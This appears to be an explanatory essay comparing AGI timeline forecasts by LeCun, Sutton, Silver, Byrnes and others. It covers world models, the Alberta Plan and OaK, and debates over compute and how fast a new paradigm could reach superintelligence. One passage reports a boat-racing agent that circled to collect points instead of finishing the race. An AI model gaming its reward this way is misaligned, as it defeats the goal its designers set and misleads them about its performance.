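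In Seoul in October 2026, Yann LeCun said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. The report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), gives no date for that breakthrough.

| Date and source | Claim | What it is about | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, position paper | A design for machines that learn like animals and people | Human- and animal-like AI | None | Perception and short-range prediction work |
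| December 2023, DailyAI | Not in the next five years | Human-level AI | Holds until December 2028 | Two years left |
| March 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast | At least a decade, probably much more | Human-level AI | Holds until at least 2034 | Over seven years left |
| January 2025, Davos | Language models lose their central place in three to five years | Industry adoption | 2028 to 2030 | Language models are still central |
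| December 2025, The Information Bottleneck | Reaching dog level is the hardest step | Animal-level AI | None | No dog-level system |
| April 2026, Brown University | At best, convinced of a good path within five years | Confidence in the approach | April 2031 | Too early to tell |
| October 2026, IT之家 | World models will bring the next breakthrough | Physical-world AI | None | Open |

None of the deadlines in the table has passed, so his forecasts cannot yet be scored. In most of them, he predicts that human-level AI will not exist by a given date, so they can be proven wrong early but confirmed only when that date passes. The exception is the Davos forecast, which requires something to happen by 2030. It has started poorly, because language models have become more widely used since he made it.

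He gave a lower limit of five years in both December 2023 and April 2026, which moved the earliest date from the end of 2028 to 2031. This could mean that nothing since 2023 has brought human-level AI closer in his view. But he gave only lower limits, and his best guess may have changed without his saying so.

### Why AMI Labs avoids the term AGI

AMI stands for advanced machine intelligence, and LeCun chose the name partly to avoid saying AGI. At a conference in Paris in February 2025, he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialized (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). He makes the same point to Manyika with the example of a $30 gadget that can beat its owner at chess.

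Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, went further in July 2026 and objected to using the term "AGI" in discussions of today's AI industry. *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, quotes him saying that the company does not chase labels. It also suggests that his position may be strategic, since it presents AMI Labs as a science-first alternative to its competitors.

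LeCun's terms affect how to read his dates. He uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in animals as well as people, so AMI Labs could reach its goal with a system that is far from AGI. He uses "human-level AI" for a system with all the abilities of a person, including physical ones. That is a harder target than AGI, which covers only intellectual work, so his dates may be too late for AGI even if he is right about robots.

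AMI Labs wants to build systems that understand the real world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan. It gives no date for any of these targets in the statements above. In June 2026, Tech Times described the company's research agenda as measured in years and reported that it had about a dozen people, no product and more than $1 billion in funding. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reported in October that AMI was building world models for industry. The only AMI forecast whose deadline has passed was about marketing. Transformer reports that LeBrun told TechCrunch in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

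### How he arrives at the dates

LeCun has not published a model behind his forecasts. He explained his reasoning most fully in his answer to Fridman, which starts with a list of things that do not work yet. Machines have to learn how the world works from video, at something like human scale. They also need a large memory and the ability to reason, to plan at several levels of detail, and to reconfigure themselves for many different situations, as the brain does. Then someone has to combine all of these into one system.

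A list like this can justify a long forecast even if no single item is very hard. Suppose five parts are missing, researchers work on all of them at once, and each unsolved part has a 50% chance of being solved in any five-year period. If the parts are solved independently, the median time until all five are ready is about fifteen years, not counting the time needed to combine them. If one discovery would solve all five, the median is five years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the parts are separate problems, and LeCun does not argue that they are. Language models give some reason to doubt it, because training on text produced translation, summarizing and programming together, and researchers had treated these as different problems.

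LeCun then adds time for problems that nobody has noticed yet. He told Fridman that there would be many and that he did not know whether they had easy solutions within his framework. In another interview he estimated five to ten years if every plan worked and no unexpected obstacle appeared, which he said would almost certainly not happen. At Brown he justified the extra time by saying that AI had always turned out harder than expected over the past 70 years.

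The history of AI supports some allowance for delay, but his own experience is mixed. He told Manyika that he had been working on prediction from video for at least ten years before the success with text, and that video proved much harder. He was also surprised at how well simple prediction worked for text. A forecaster who assumed that everything would be harder than expected would have missed that success, the most important development in AI of the last decade.

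LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. He told Fridman that nobody will find the secret of AGI and switch on a machine, and that systems as intelligent as a cat or a parrot will come first. This makes W and S hard to separate in his forecast, since the ideas and the scaling would arrive together over many years. Byrnes expects at most about two years of warning. If LeCun is right, governments and safety researchers will see animal-level machines before they have to deal with human-level ones.

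Computing power plays a smaller part in his reasoning. In 2024 he estimated that matching the human brain would take between 100,000 and a million AI graphics processors (GPUs), and that hardware might reach that level within a couple of decades. Companies already operate clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, so the hardware for a first system exists if his lower figure is right. He said new hardware was needed mainly to make such systems cheap and widespread.

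### Whether world models are where GPT-2 was

Oliver Cameron, chief executive of the world-model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Its successor had 175 billion and was trained on far more text. If world models followed the same course, large improvements would be only a few years away, much sooner than LeCun's dates suggest.

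Cameron's comparison to GPT-2 is about products such as his own, which generate video of a world that a user can move through. LeCun thinks generating pixels is the wrong approach, but the comparison also fits V-JEPA 2 in size, since that model has a billion parameters. Cameron has something to gain from the comparison, because it lets his company promise investors an improvement like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

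The comparison is least convincing on data. The extra text OpenAI wanted for GPT-3 was already online, but most of the first-person video of ordinary tasks that world models need does not exist yet, so startups are paying people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, of which only 168 hours, all from one collection, were filmed from a first-person view. The researchers had to sample those hours far more often than their share for them to affect training. The robot data, which also records the actions, came to less than 62 hours.

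## Timeline claims for learning from experience

LeCun's models learn mostly by watching, whereas Sutton and Silver think the missing idea is a system that learns by acting and keeps learning for as long as it runs. Sutton has published a numbered research plan and put odds on human-level AI by 2030 and 2040, so his forecast contains more that can be checked than LeCun's. Ilya Sutskever, Karpathy, François Chollet and Marcus also think something about human learning or reasoning is missing, and all four have given dates.

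### Why Sutton would not start from a language model

Many people who agree that AI must learn on the job expect to add this ability to a language model. In September 2025, Patel argued to Sutton that pretraining gives a model sensible first guesses, so it succeeds some of the time, and experience can then improve those guesses. Sutton rejected this partly because he thinks a language model has no goal. In his view, predicting the next token does not change the world, and in normal use the model gets no feedback on whether its output was right. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can check its own guesses, and anything people teach it, against the reward.

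When Patel pointed out that models trained to solve Olympiad problems have a goal, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. Sutton's argument is therefore stronger against models that are only pretrained than against the models companies now sell, which also learn from rewards.

Sutton's other reason is historical. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods which improve with more computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. This happened in chess, go and image recognition. He concedes that a developer could in principle start with human knowledge and add learning later, but he told Patel that in practice researchers became attached to the knowledge and lost to people whose methods scaled. He also called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

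Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn a great deal by imitation, and gave the example of Arctic hunters, who could not work out for themselves how to catch a seal and prepare it safely. Sutton granted the example but called such learning a thin layer on top of trial and error. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy replied in October 2025 that zebras can run soon after birth because evolution has already supplied most of the ability. He regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. If he is right, a system that starts from nothing may need far more experience than any animal gets in its lifetime, which would lengthen the scale-up time S.

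### The Alberta Plan

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, described twelve steps toward an agent that learns continually in a world far more complex than itself. They called it a plan for the next five to ten years, which means 2027 to 2032. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Learn to predict a number from fixed inputs while the right answer keeps drifting.
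2. Build new features (useful combinations of inputs) and discard poor ones.
3. Do the same with a continuous stream of experience, in which each moment depends on the last.
4. Choose actions as well as make predictions.
5. Predict the average reward over a life with no end point.
6. Develop test problems that never end, unlike most games.
7. Plan ahead to raise the average reward.
8. Build a first prototype, which learns what each single action does and plans with that knowledge.
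9. Learn which possibilities are worth thinking about.
10. Build a second prototype, which sets itself subtasks and learns a skill for each.
11. Build a third prototype, Oak, which keeps replacing subtasks and skills that turn out to be useless.
12. Show that such an agent can increase the intelligence of a person or another agent.

Step 1 looks trivial, but it contains the problem that has held up the rest. The learner adjusts each weight by the rule

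new wᵢ = wᵢ + αᵢ · (y* − y) · xᵢ

- wᵢ is the weight on input i, and xᵢ is that input, rescaled to a standard range.
- y* is the right answer, and y is the learner's prediction.
- αᵢ is the step size, which sets how far this weight moves after an error.

In conventional methods, an expert often chooses a single step size for all the weights. Sutton and his co-authors want the learner to find a separate step size for each weight, so that weights holding settled knowledge barely move and a new example changes only the few that need changing. Without separate step sizes, training a network on one new example at a time damages what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, cites a 2024 result that Adam and RMSProp, two of the most common training algorithms, are unsuited to adapting step sizes even in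 a simple continual-learning problem.

### OaK and the state of the plan

Oak, now written OaK for "options and knowledge", has since become the center of Sutton's program. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking toward a door until you reach it. Knowledge is what the agent expects to follow from each option. *The Oak Architecture*, from NeurIPS, lists the steps by which an agent would build up its own concepts. The agent constructs a feature, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of where the option leads, and plans with the model. Sutton compares this to a baby who discovers that a toy makes a sound and then tries to make the sound happen again.

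Richard Sutton expects repeated cycles to produce increasingly abstract knowledge. In a July 2026 talk, covered in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he said that a world model should be able to answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" The least tested part of his design is the step from learning about toys to answering questions about jobs.

In 2025 Sutton divided OaK into eight parts and graded the progress on each. According to the blogger galtay, the grades ranged from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Some parts would be finished if researchers could do continual deep learning, and some look easy but have to wait for the others.

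In a May 2026 lecture, Sutton said that the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still didn't have it, and that this was the main reason he could not show OaK working at large scale (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called step 2 of the plan almost the most important one and hoped for a much better form of continual deep learning "in the next couple years".

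His proposed solution combines separate step sizes with continual backprop, an algorithm his group published in *Nature*. Ordinary training uses random weights only at the start, whereas continual backprop keeps adding a few units with random weights so that the network always has new ones to learn with.

Almost four years into the Alberta Plan, which was expected to take five to ten years, step 2 of 12 was still open. The delay is a little smaller than this suggests, because researchers can work on any step at any time, and several later steps mostly repeat the early ones in harder settings. But if step 2 takes until 2028, only four years will remain before the ten-year mark in 2032 for everything that depends on it. Sutton and colleagues warned in 2022 that the last steps were the least concrete.

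In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from experience. Both had been at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) reported that the company and Sutton aimed to have a prototype showing "AGI signs of life" by 2030. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" before it can support AI's more ambitious goals.

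Two of Javed's remarks to Sequoia Capital affect how long scaling up would take. He doubts that anyone could apply the new algorithms to an existing language model, because a network has to start learning how to learn at the beginning of its training. A company would therefore have to train a model from scratch. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, and he thinks this keeps the large laboratories from trying.

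Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, which Javed thinks is possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported this by assuming that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months. At that rate, efficiency improves tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten, so his arithmetic supports only the ten-year date, and only if such a mind could run on 2,000 watts today.

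### Sutton's odds

Sutton gives the fullest version of his forecast in *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides whose newest data are from 2014. He gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never arrives, either because people destroy themselves first or for some other reason.

Sutton's dates cover W + S, not just the discovery time W, even though he often speaks of "understanding intelligence" rather than building AGI. The slides define human-level AI as the point when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as themselves. Amii (2022), the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific advisor, gives a similar definition from one of his talks, but with beings more intelligent than people. He seems to expect S to be short, since he told his May 2026 audience that the core design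 might fit in about five pages of code. His dates also cover anyone's success, not just his own group's. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) reports his odds as the chance of "someone" creating an AI not unlike human beings.

| When | Sutton's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 2015 | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never |
| October 2022 | About 25% by 2030 |
| 2025, after his Turing Award | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
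| July 2026 | Perhaps 5, 10 or even 20 years away |
| July 2026 | Median of 2040, perhaps 10 years sooner or 20 later |

The 2025 figures come from BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. The last row comes from an interview in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), where Sutton presented the numbers as the industry's estimate rather than his own.

Sutton's odds have stayed the same for about ten years, even though the time left has shrunk. A 25% chance spread over the fifteen years from 2015 to 2030 is about 2% a year. In 2025, with about five years left, the same 25% was more than 5% a year, while going from 25% to 50% during the 2030s takes only about 4% a year. Taken literally, the 2025 forecast makes success less likely in a typical year of the 2030s than in the late 2020s, but Sutton argues that the chance rises every year as computing gets cheaper. The odds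 look more like a rough judgment he repeats than the result of a calculation.

### Silver and the case of AlphaZero

In 2025, Silver and his former teacher Sutton wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarizes as a call to move beyond human data to systems that learn from their own interactions. Silver then left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised more than $1 billion in April 2026. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without human data. Silver has described the method in general terms but given no date for reaching the goal, and the publication Transformer expects no product for quite some time.

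Sutton's best evidence is still AlphaZero, which used no human games. It starts with a network that plays at random and learns by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network to choose which moves to examine and to estimate who is winning. After the game, training adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose and the final result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, started from human games, and the versions that learned without them beat it easily. Sutton sees this as another example of the bitter lesson, since removing human knowledge made the system stronger.

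AlphaZero's programmers gave it the exact rules, so it could play tens of millions of games at high speed and look ahead without error. Most work offers neither advantage. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that go and mathematics come with known models, and that he could think of no real case in which a system learned its own model and then planned with it. This is slightly overstated, because V-JEPA 2 does so over short spans, as did MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that was not given the rules. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is more accurate.

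AlphaZero also had a clear reward, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Real-world goals are harder to score. In one early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race, as Transformer recounts. Rewards can also be rare. Patel asked how an agent could learn from founding a company, which might bring a reward only once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns to predict its long-term success and treats any rise in that prediction as a reward. A player who captures a piece feels closer to winning, and this reinforces the move. The method works well in games, but it depends on predictions that are already fairly good, and a first-time founder has little to base them on.

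Skills also don't transfer easily. DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game. Sutton told Patel that this was only how the researchers set it up, but he also said that nobody has good automatic methods for making learning in one situation help in another. His plan needs such methods. DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, which has far more possible actions than Go, began by imitating human players.

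Physical experience is slow as well. Sutton is helping to build a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing that aims to have robots survive months of trial and error instead of days. If agents have to learn in real time, S could be much longer than it was for AlphaZero, though developers could copy a trained agent instead of training each one from scratch. The gap of more than twenty years between TD-Gammon and AlphaGo also gives some reason for caution, because Sutton described AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s.

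### Sutskever, Karpathy, Chollet and Marcus

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says that the "age of scaling" lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI has returned to an age of research. In November 2025 he told Patel that a system that can learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He thinks current methods will keep improving but fall short, because models generalize much less reliably than people do.

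Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away because models still lacked continual learning and could not use a computer as an employee does. He considered these problems solvable but difficult, and said that after about fifteen years of watching AI predictions, a decade felt right. He disagrees with Sutton about how to solve them. He thinks reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn, since a long attempt gives the model only one signal of success or failure, at the end, and he expects developers to build on language models.

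Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks the missing ingredient is program synthesis, in which a system writes a small program to solve each new problem. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five because models had started to adapt to unfamiliar problems while working on them. He had seen their inability to do this as the main obstacle.

Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, because he thinks networks alone fail on cases unlike their training data. His forecasts are mostly about when AGI will not arrive. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that it would not exist by 2029. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will complete at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

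| Person | Missing ingredient | Date or range | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Continual learning and self-made abstractions | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Cheaper computing, few open problems |
| Silver | Learning without human data | None | AlphaZero's success |
| Sutskever | Generalizing as reliably as people | 2030 to 2045 | Current methods will fall short |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, better use of computers | About 2035 | Problems are solvable but hard |
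| Chollet | Program synthesis | About 2030 | Models have begun to adapt |
| Marcus | Symbols and rules | Not by 2029 | Networks fail on unfamiliar cases |

The estimates from Sutskever, Karpathy and Chollet predate the mathematical proofs of 2026. Karpathy's date also fits badly in the new-paradigm branch because he expects AGI to grow out of language models. Using it as a value for W + S would mix the two branches.

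### How forecasts of this kind have turned out

All of these researchers reached their dates in much the same way, by judging how long the open problems they knew of would take to solve. Psychologists call this the inside view, as opposed to the outside view, which starts from how long similar projects took.

People who estimate how long a project will take from its own plan usually underestimate. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 56, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. A plan includes only the problems someone has noticed, so unexpected ones can only add time. AGI is probably harder to estimate this way than a thesis, because nobody has built one before.

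In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997 for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. Sutton's program has had a similar delay. His slides from about 2015 named one key technical problem, finding an efficient way for an agent to learn as it goes, and in 2026 he was still waiting for a reliable method.

Sutton, Chollet, LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta models the brain's cortex, disagree about what AI is missing. Yet each has at some point suggested that his own approach could succeed within about ten years if things went well. Most of them must be wrong about what is missing, unless AGI needs a combination of their ideas. Because they disagree about the problems, their similar dates probably reflect a shared sense of what is ambitious but achievable more than their analysis of those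 problems.

But many AI forecasts have been too slow. Sutton's slides projected that a computer would become go champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and the top-ranked player a year later. Sutton also told Patel that neural networks' success at language had surprised him. The expert panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize problems looks too slow as well.

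Simon and Newell erred in predicting the success of an approach they were working on themselves. The go projection extended the trend of one family of search programs, and it failed because deep learning, which the projection did not include, broke the trend. A forecaster can therefore expect Sutton's plan to take longer than he hopes and still think his 50% by 2040 is reasonable or even too low, since that figure includes the chance that someone else succeeds first with a different approach.

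## Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AGI

LeCun and Sutton are trying to build the systems they forecast. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, hopes such efforts keep failing until someone has a better plan for making the systems safe, so his dates are not research goals. He explains his dates more fully than the other critics do, by dividing the remaining work into three tasks.

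He expects brain-like AGI, meaning software that learns by the same principles as the human brain without copying any particular person's brain. In June 2025, he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that the new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or 2030 to 2050. In January 2026, he revised *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* and gave the same range, adding that the true figure might be lower or higher. He added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026 but did not change the range.

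Byrnes does not say how much probability lies outside the range. One simple assumption is that 10% falls before the range, 10% falls after it, and the other 80% is spread evenly over the twenty years, at 4 percentage points a year. That gives an 18% chance of brain-like AGI within seven years and a 30% chance within ten.

### The human cortex as evidence

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes believes that all of it runs more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from a random state and learns during a person's life. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories about what the layers do, but the theories conflict and have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes infers that nobody has found the real algorithm yet, because anyone with a complete and correct theory could write a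 program that sees, speaks, reasons and runs companies.

He also thinks the algorithm is fairly simple. The genome has to encode the brain's design, and it is small. Evolution also had little time to change that design after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet the same design later let humans develop farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. People can also learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project first.

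The brain is strong evidence that a general learning algorithm can exist, but whether AI researchers lack one is more open to dispute. One commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex), thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, which is to build a predictive model of the world. On that view, language models lack something found elsewhere in the brain, and AGI will probably be a language model with additions. Byrnes, answering a similar suggestion, said the cortex is the important part, and that language-model developers already know about the brain's other methods, such as temporal-difference learning, and use them where they help.

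Even if the algorithm is simple, it may take a long time to find. In 2025 Byrnes compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis and said that a hard problem may have a short and elegant solution. The comparison has become awkward for him, because he expects language models to be no more than useful tools in finding the new paradigm, and AI systems helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, according to VentureBeat.

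### Three tasks

Byrnes separates the work as follows:

1. Find out how the parts of the brain that learn from scratch do their learning.
2. Find out enough about the rest of the brain to guide that learning.
3. Write the software, debug it, speed it up and train it.

A part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its early output is random and becomes useful only through experience. Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain's volume in this category, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and calls it the learning subsystem. He writes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* that researchers could plausibly discover its main operating principles within a decade or two, but that it could take longer.

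Byrnes is fairly optimistic about the speed of progress because a builder needs to know the brain's learning procedure, not what a brain has learned. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, he compares this to training a convolutional network, a common kind of image-recognition system, which an engineer can do without knowing what any unit in the finished network does. Understanding the whole brain would be a far larger job. He also points out that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, so a neglected approach can become important quickly.

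The argument against quick success is that neuroscientists have not succeeded despite decades of work and billions of dollars. Byrnes doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, judging by the current state and recent pace of the research. He does not say which research he has in mind, and one critic wondered whether he was withholding arguments that might help people build the system. His forecast depends largely on this estimate, which outsiders cannot check.

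Byrnes calls the remaining 10% or so of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. It contains reactions that the genome specifies in advance. A mouse's brainstem, for example, detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird, and makes the mouse run. The steering subsystem also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes suggests that a squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and a person for gaining social status, which is partly why similar learning algorithms produce such different animals.

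Working out the whole steering subsystem would be a huge job, but Byrnes thinks AGI needs only a small part of it. He tentatively lists a drive for curiosity, perhaps a drive to pay attention to human language and activities, and perhaps some signals that help set up the learning subsystem. Machine-learning researchers have already studied curiosity, which helped RL agents beat the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and software can easily detect human speech. He says a competent researcher might get this part right after a couple of tries, or it might turn out to be very hard.

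Byrnes leaves drives such as hunger, fear of spiders and affection off his short list of drives an AGI would need. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths, who lack some of the usual social instincts, can still master science and carry out elaborate plans. This shows that some drives are unnecessary, but sociopaths still have most human drives, so it doesn't show that a short list is enough. Byrnes admits he does not know what belongs on the list. He also suspects that a system with only curiosity might study patterns in clouds forever and ignore people.

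In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, another researcher praises Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems, but has proposed since 2016 that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. If general intelligence depends on many of them, the list of signals needed would be much longer, and working out the steering subsystem could take as long as finding the learning algorithm.

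Byrnes allows "only a couple years" for building, debugging and training the system, although he says nobody can be sure. His overall range is therefore roughly his estimate for the learning subsystem plus a few years. The discovery time W covers the two reverse-engineering tasks and makes up nearly all of the time until AGI.

### Why he expects a short scale-up

Byrnes guesses that getting from the new paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, where 30 person-years is fifteen people working for two years. He expects this step to take between zero and two years, and thinks a single training run might cover all of it. By his account, the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

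Byrnes's reason is that a brain-like system would lack the head start that language models get from human writing. It would have to work its way up to human understanding on its own, and few people would notice it until it could do things that language models can't. By then it would already be using language and solving unfamiliar problems. Byrnes cannot think of an obstacle that would let the system get that far but stop it short of superintelligence.

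He thinks improvement would be easy after that. Developers could make the system larger and faster, run many copies and combine what the copies learned. If they got stuck, they could look for missing details in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once someone understood the main principles.

Byrnes's scale-up is short partly because he starts the clock when the new system does something that language models cannot do. Language models keep improving and now help to prove famous theorems, so a brain-like system would have to be much better to attract attention now than in 2025. This makes his prediction of little warning more plausible, but it doesn't show that the new method would improve quickly, because starting the clock at the first working demonstration would give a longer S and a shorter W.

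### How much computing it would need

Byrnes also expects S to be short because he thinks the hardware will be cheap. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. That is about 2×10²² arithmetic operations if the comparison is GPT-4, which took about 2×10²⁵.

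He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia chips built for data centers, and to train the system in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s can perform roughly 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the run would take

2×10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2×10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

This roughly agrees with his estimate. A single gaming card is about a hundred times slower than the ten H100s, so it would need more than six years. Byrnes says one card might take "many months", which would be possible only if the computation were even smaller.

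Other estimates are much higher. One commenter used a figure of about 3×10²³ operations for a human brain's lifetime computation, which would take the same ten chips almost a year. LeCun's estimate for matching the brain, 100,000 to a million GPUs, is at least 100,000 times Byrnes's single card. If LeCun is closer to the truth, developers of the new paradigm would need data centers as enormous as those of language-model companies, and S would depend on how fast they could pay for and build them.

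### Whether weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied in detail in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weak versions of any new method to appear before good ones. Developers would probably combine these early versions with language models to get useful results sooner, and AI would then improve more gradually than Byrnes expects. Greenblatt also thinks early versions would waste computing power. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

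Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he does not expect the bad versions to impress anyone. A system missing an essential part would do worse than existing language models. He also doubts that developers could usefully mix imitation into it. For example, when Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. Byrnes thinks she would learn less if her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up. He accepts that predicting what Bob would say is helpful, but does not count that as imitation.

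Greenblatt replied that people do learn by imitation, whatever one calls it. Language models do more of it because they are trained on far more data, and he thinks developers could find some way to use that data in a brain-like system.

The history of Go partly supports both Greenblatt and Byrnes. AlphaGo, a mixed system, came first, as Greenblatt would expect, and a stronger program that used no human games followed within two years, as Byrnes would expect. A gap that short would give the world only a little warning.

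Another commenter argued that progress would be slower because evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers who found a few of them might have a weak or very expensive AGI, and then need a long time to find the rest. Someone else answered that a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This comparison fits researchers who copy the brain directly, but those who invent their own methods are more likely to go through useful intermediate stages.

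### How long a simple idea takes to refine

Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting from that core to today's systems took years of research. A brain-like algorithm could be just as simple and still take years to refine.

Byrnes first responded by asking what developers had changed since 2019 to get the same results with less computing power. He concluded in 2026 that the usual story of a long series of improvements was somewhat misleading. To the extent that it was true, he thought the improvements came from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing, which a brain-like system would not share. This reply depends on his hardware estimate. If the first brain-like systems need large clusters, their developers will have to do much of the same slow work to make training more efficient.

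Byrnes uses AlphaZero as an example of fast progress, because reaching the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work and going far beyond it takes little more. Greenblatt points out that a version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned only Go, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. He estimated that moving from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing.

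For AI in general, he expects slower gains. In his estimate, a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it. If every tenfold increase in computing adds only 1.2 standard deviations, as he expects for AI near the level of top humans, the same 5.5 steps would take

10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much computing

How much time this adds depends on how many chips it takes to reach a skilled human level. If ten are enough, 300 times as many is 3,000, which a large company could easily obtain. If it takes LeCun's 100,000, 300 times as many is 30 million. So Greenblatt's estimates add little time to Byrnes's short S if Byrnes is right about the hardware, but a lot if he is wrong.

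In a looser comparison, Byrnes likened language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, if this comparison held, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work. The new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That is very different from a small team building a superintelligence on a few chips.

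### The chance within ten years

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that if language models do not lead to AGI, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field, and neuroscientists still haven't found the brain's core algorithm.

Another commenter replied that computing had recently become cheap enough to change the odds. In 2025, performing the 3×10²³ operations that a brain might do in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. Far more researchers could then afford experiments on that scale. The commenter thought this justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years without help from language models, and later gave about 20% if progress on language models fizzled. The first reader asked why one lifetime was the right comparison, since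 evolution used much more data. The commenter thought both comparisons deserved some weight.

These figures are a little below the 30% that comes from spreading probability evenly across Byrnes's range. People can therefore reject his prediction of a sudden jump to superintelligence and still largely agree with him about the next ten years.

### The exchange over 2032

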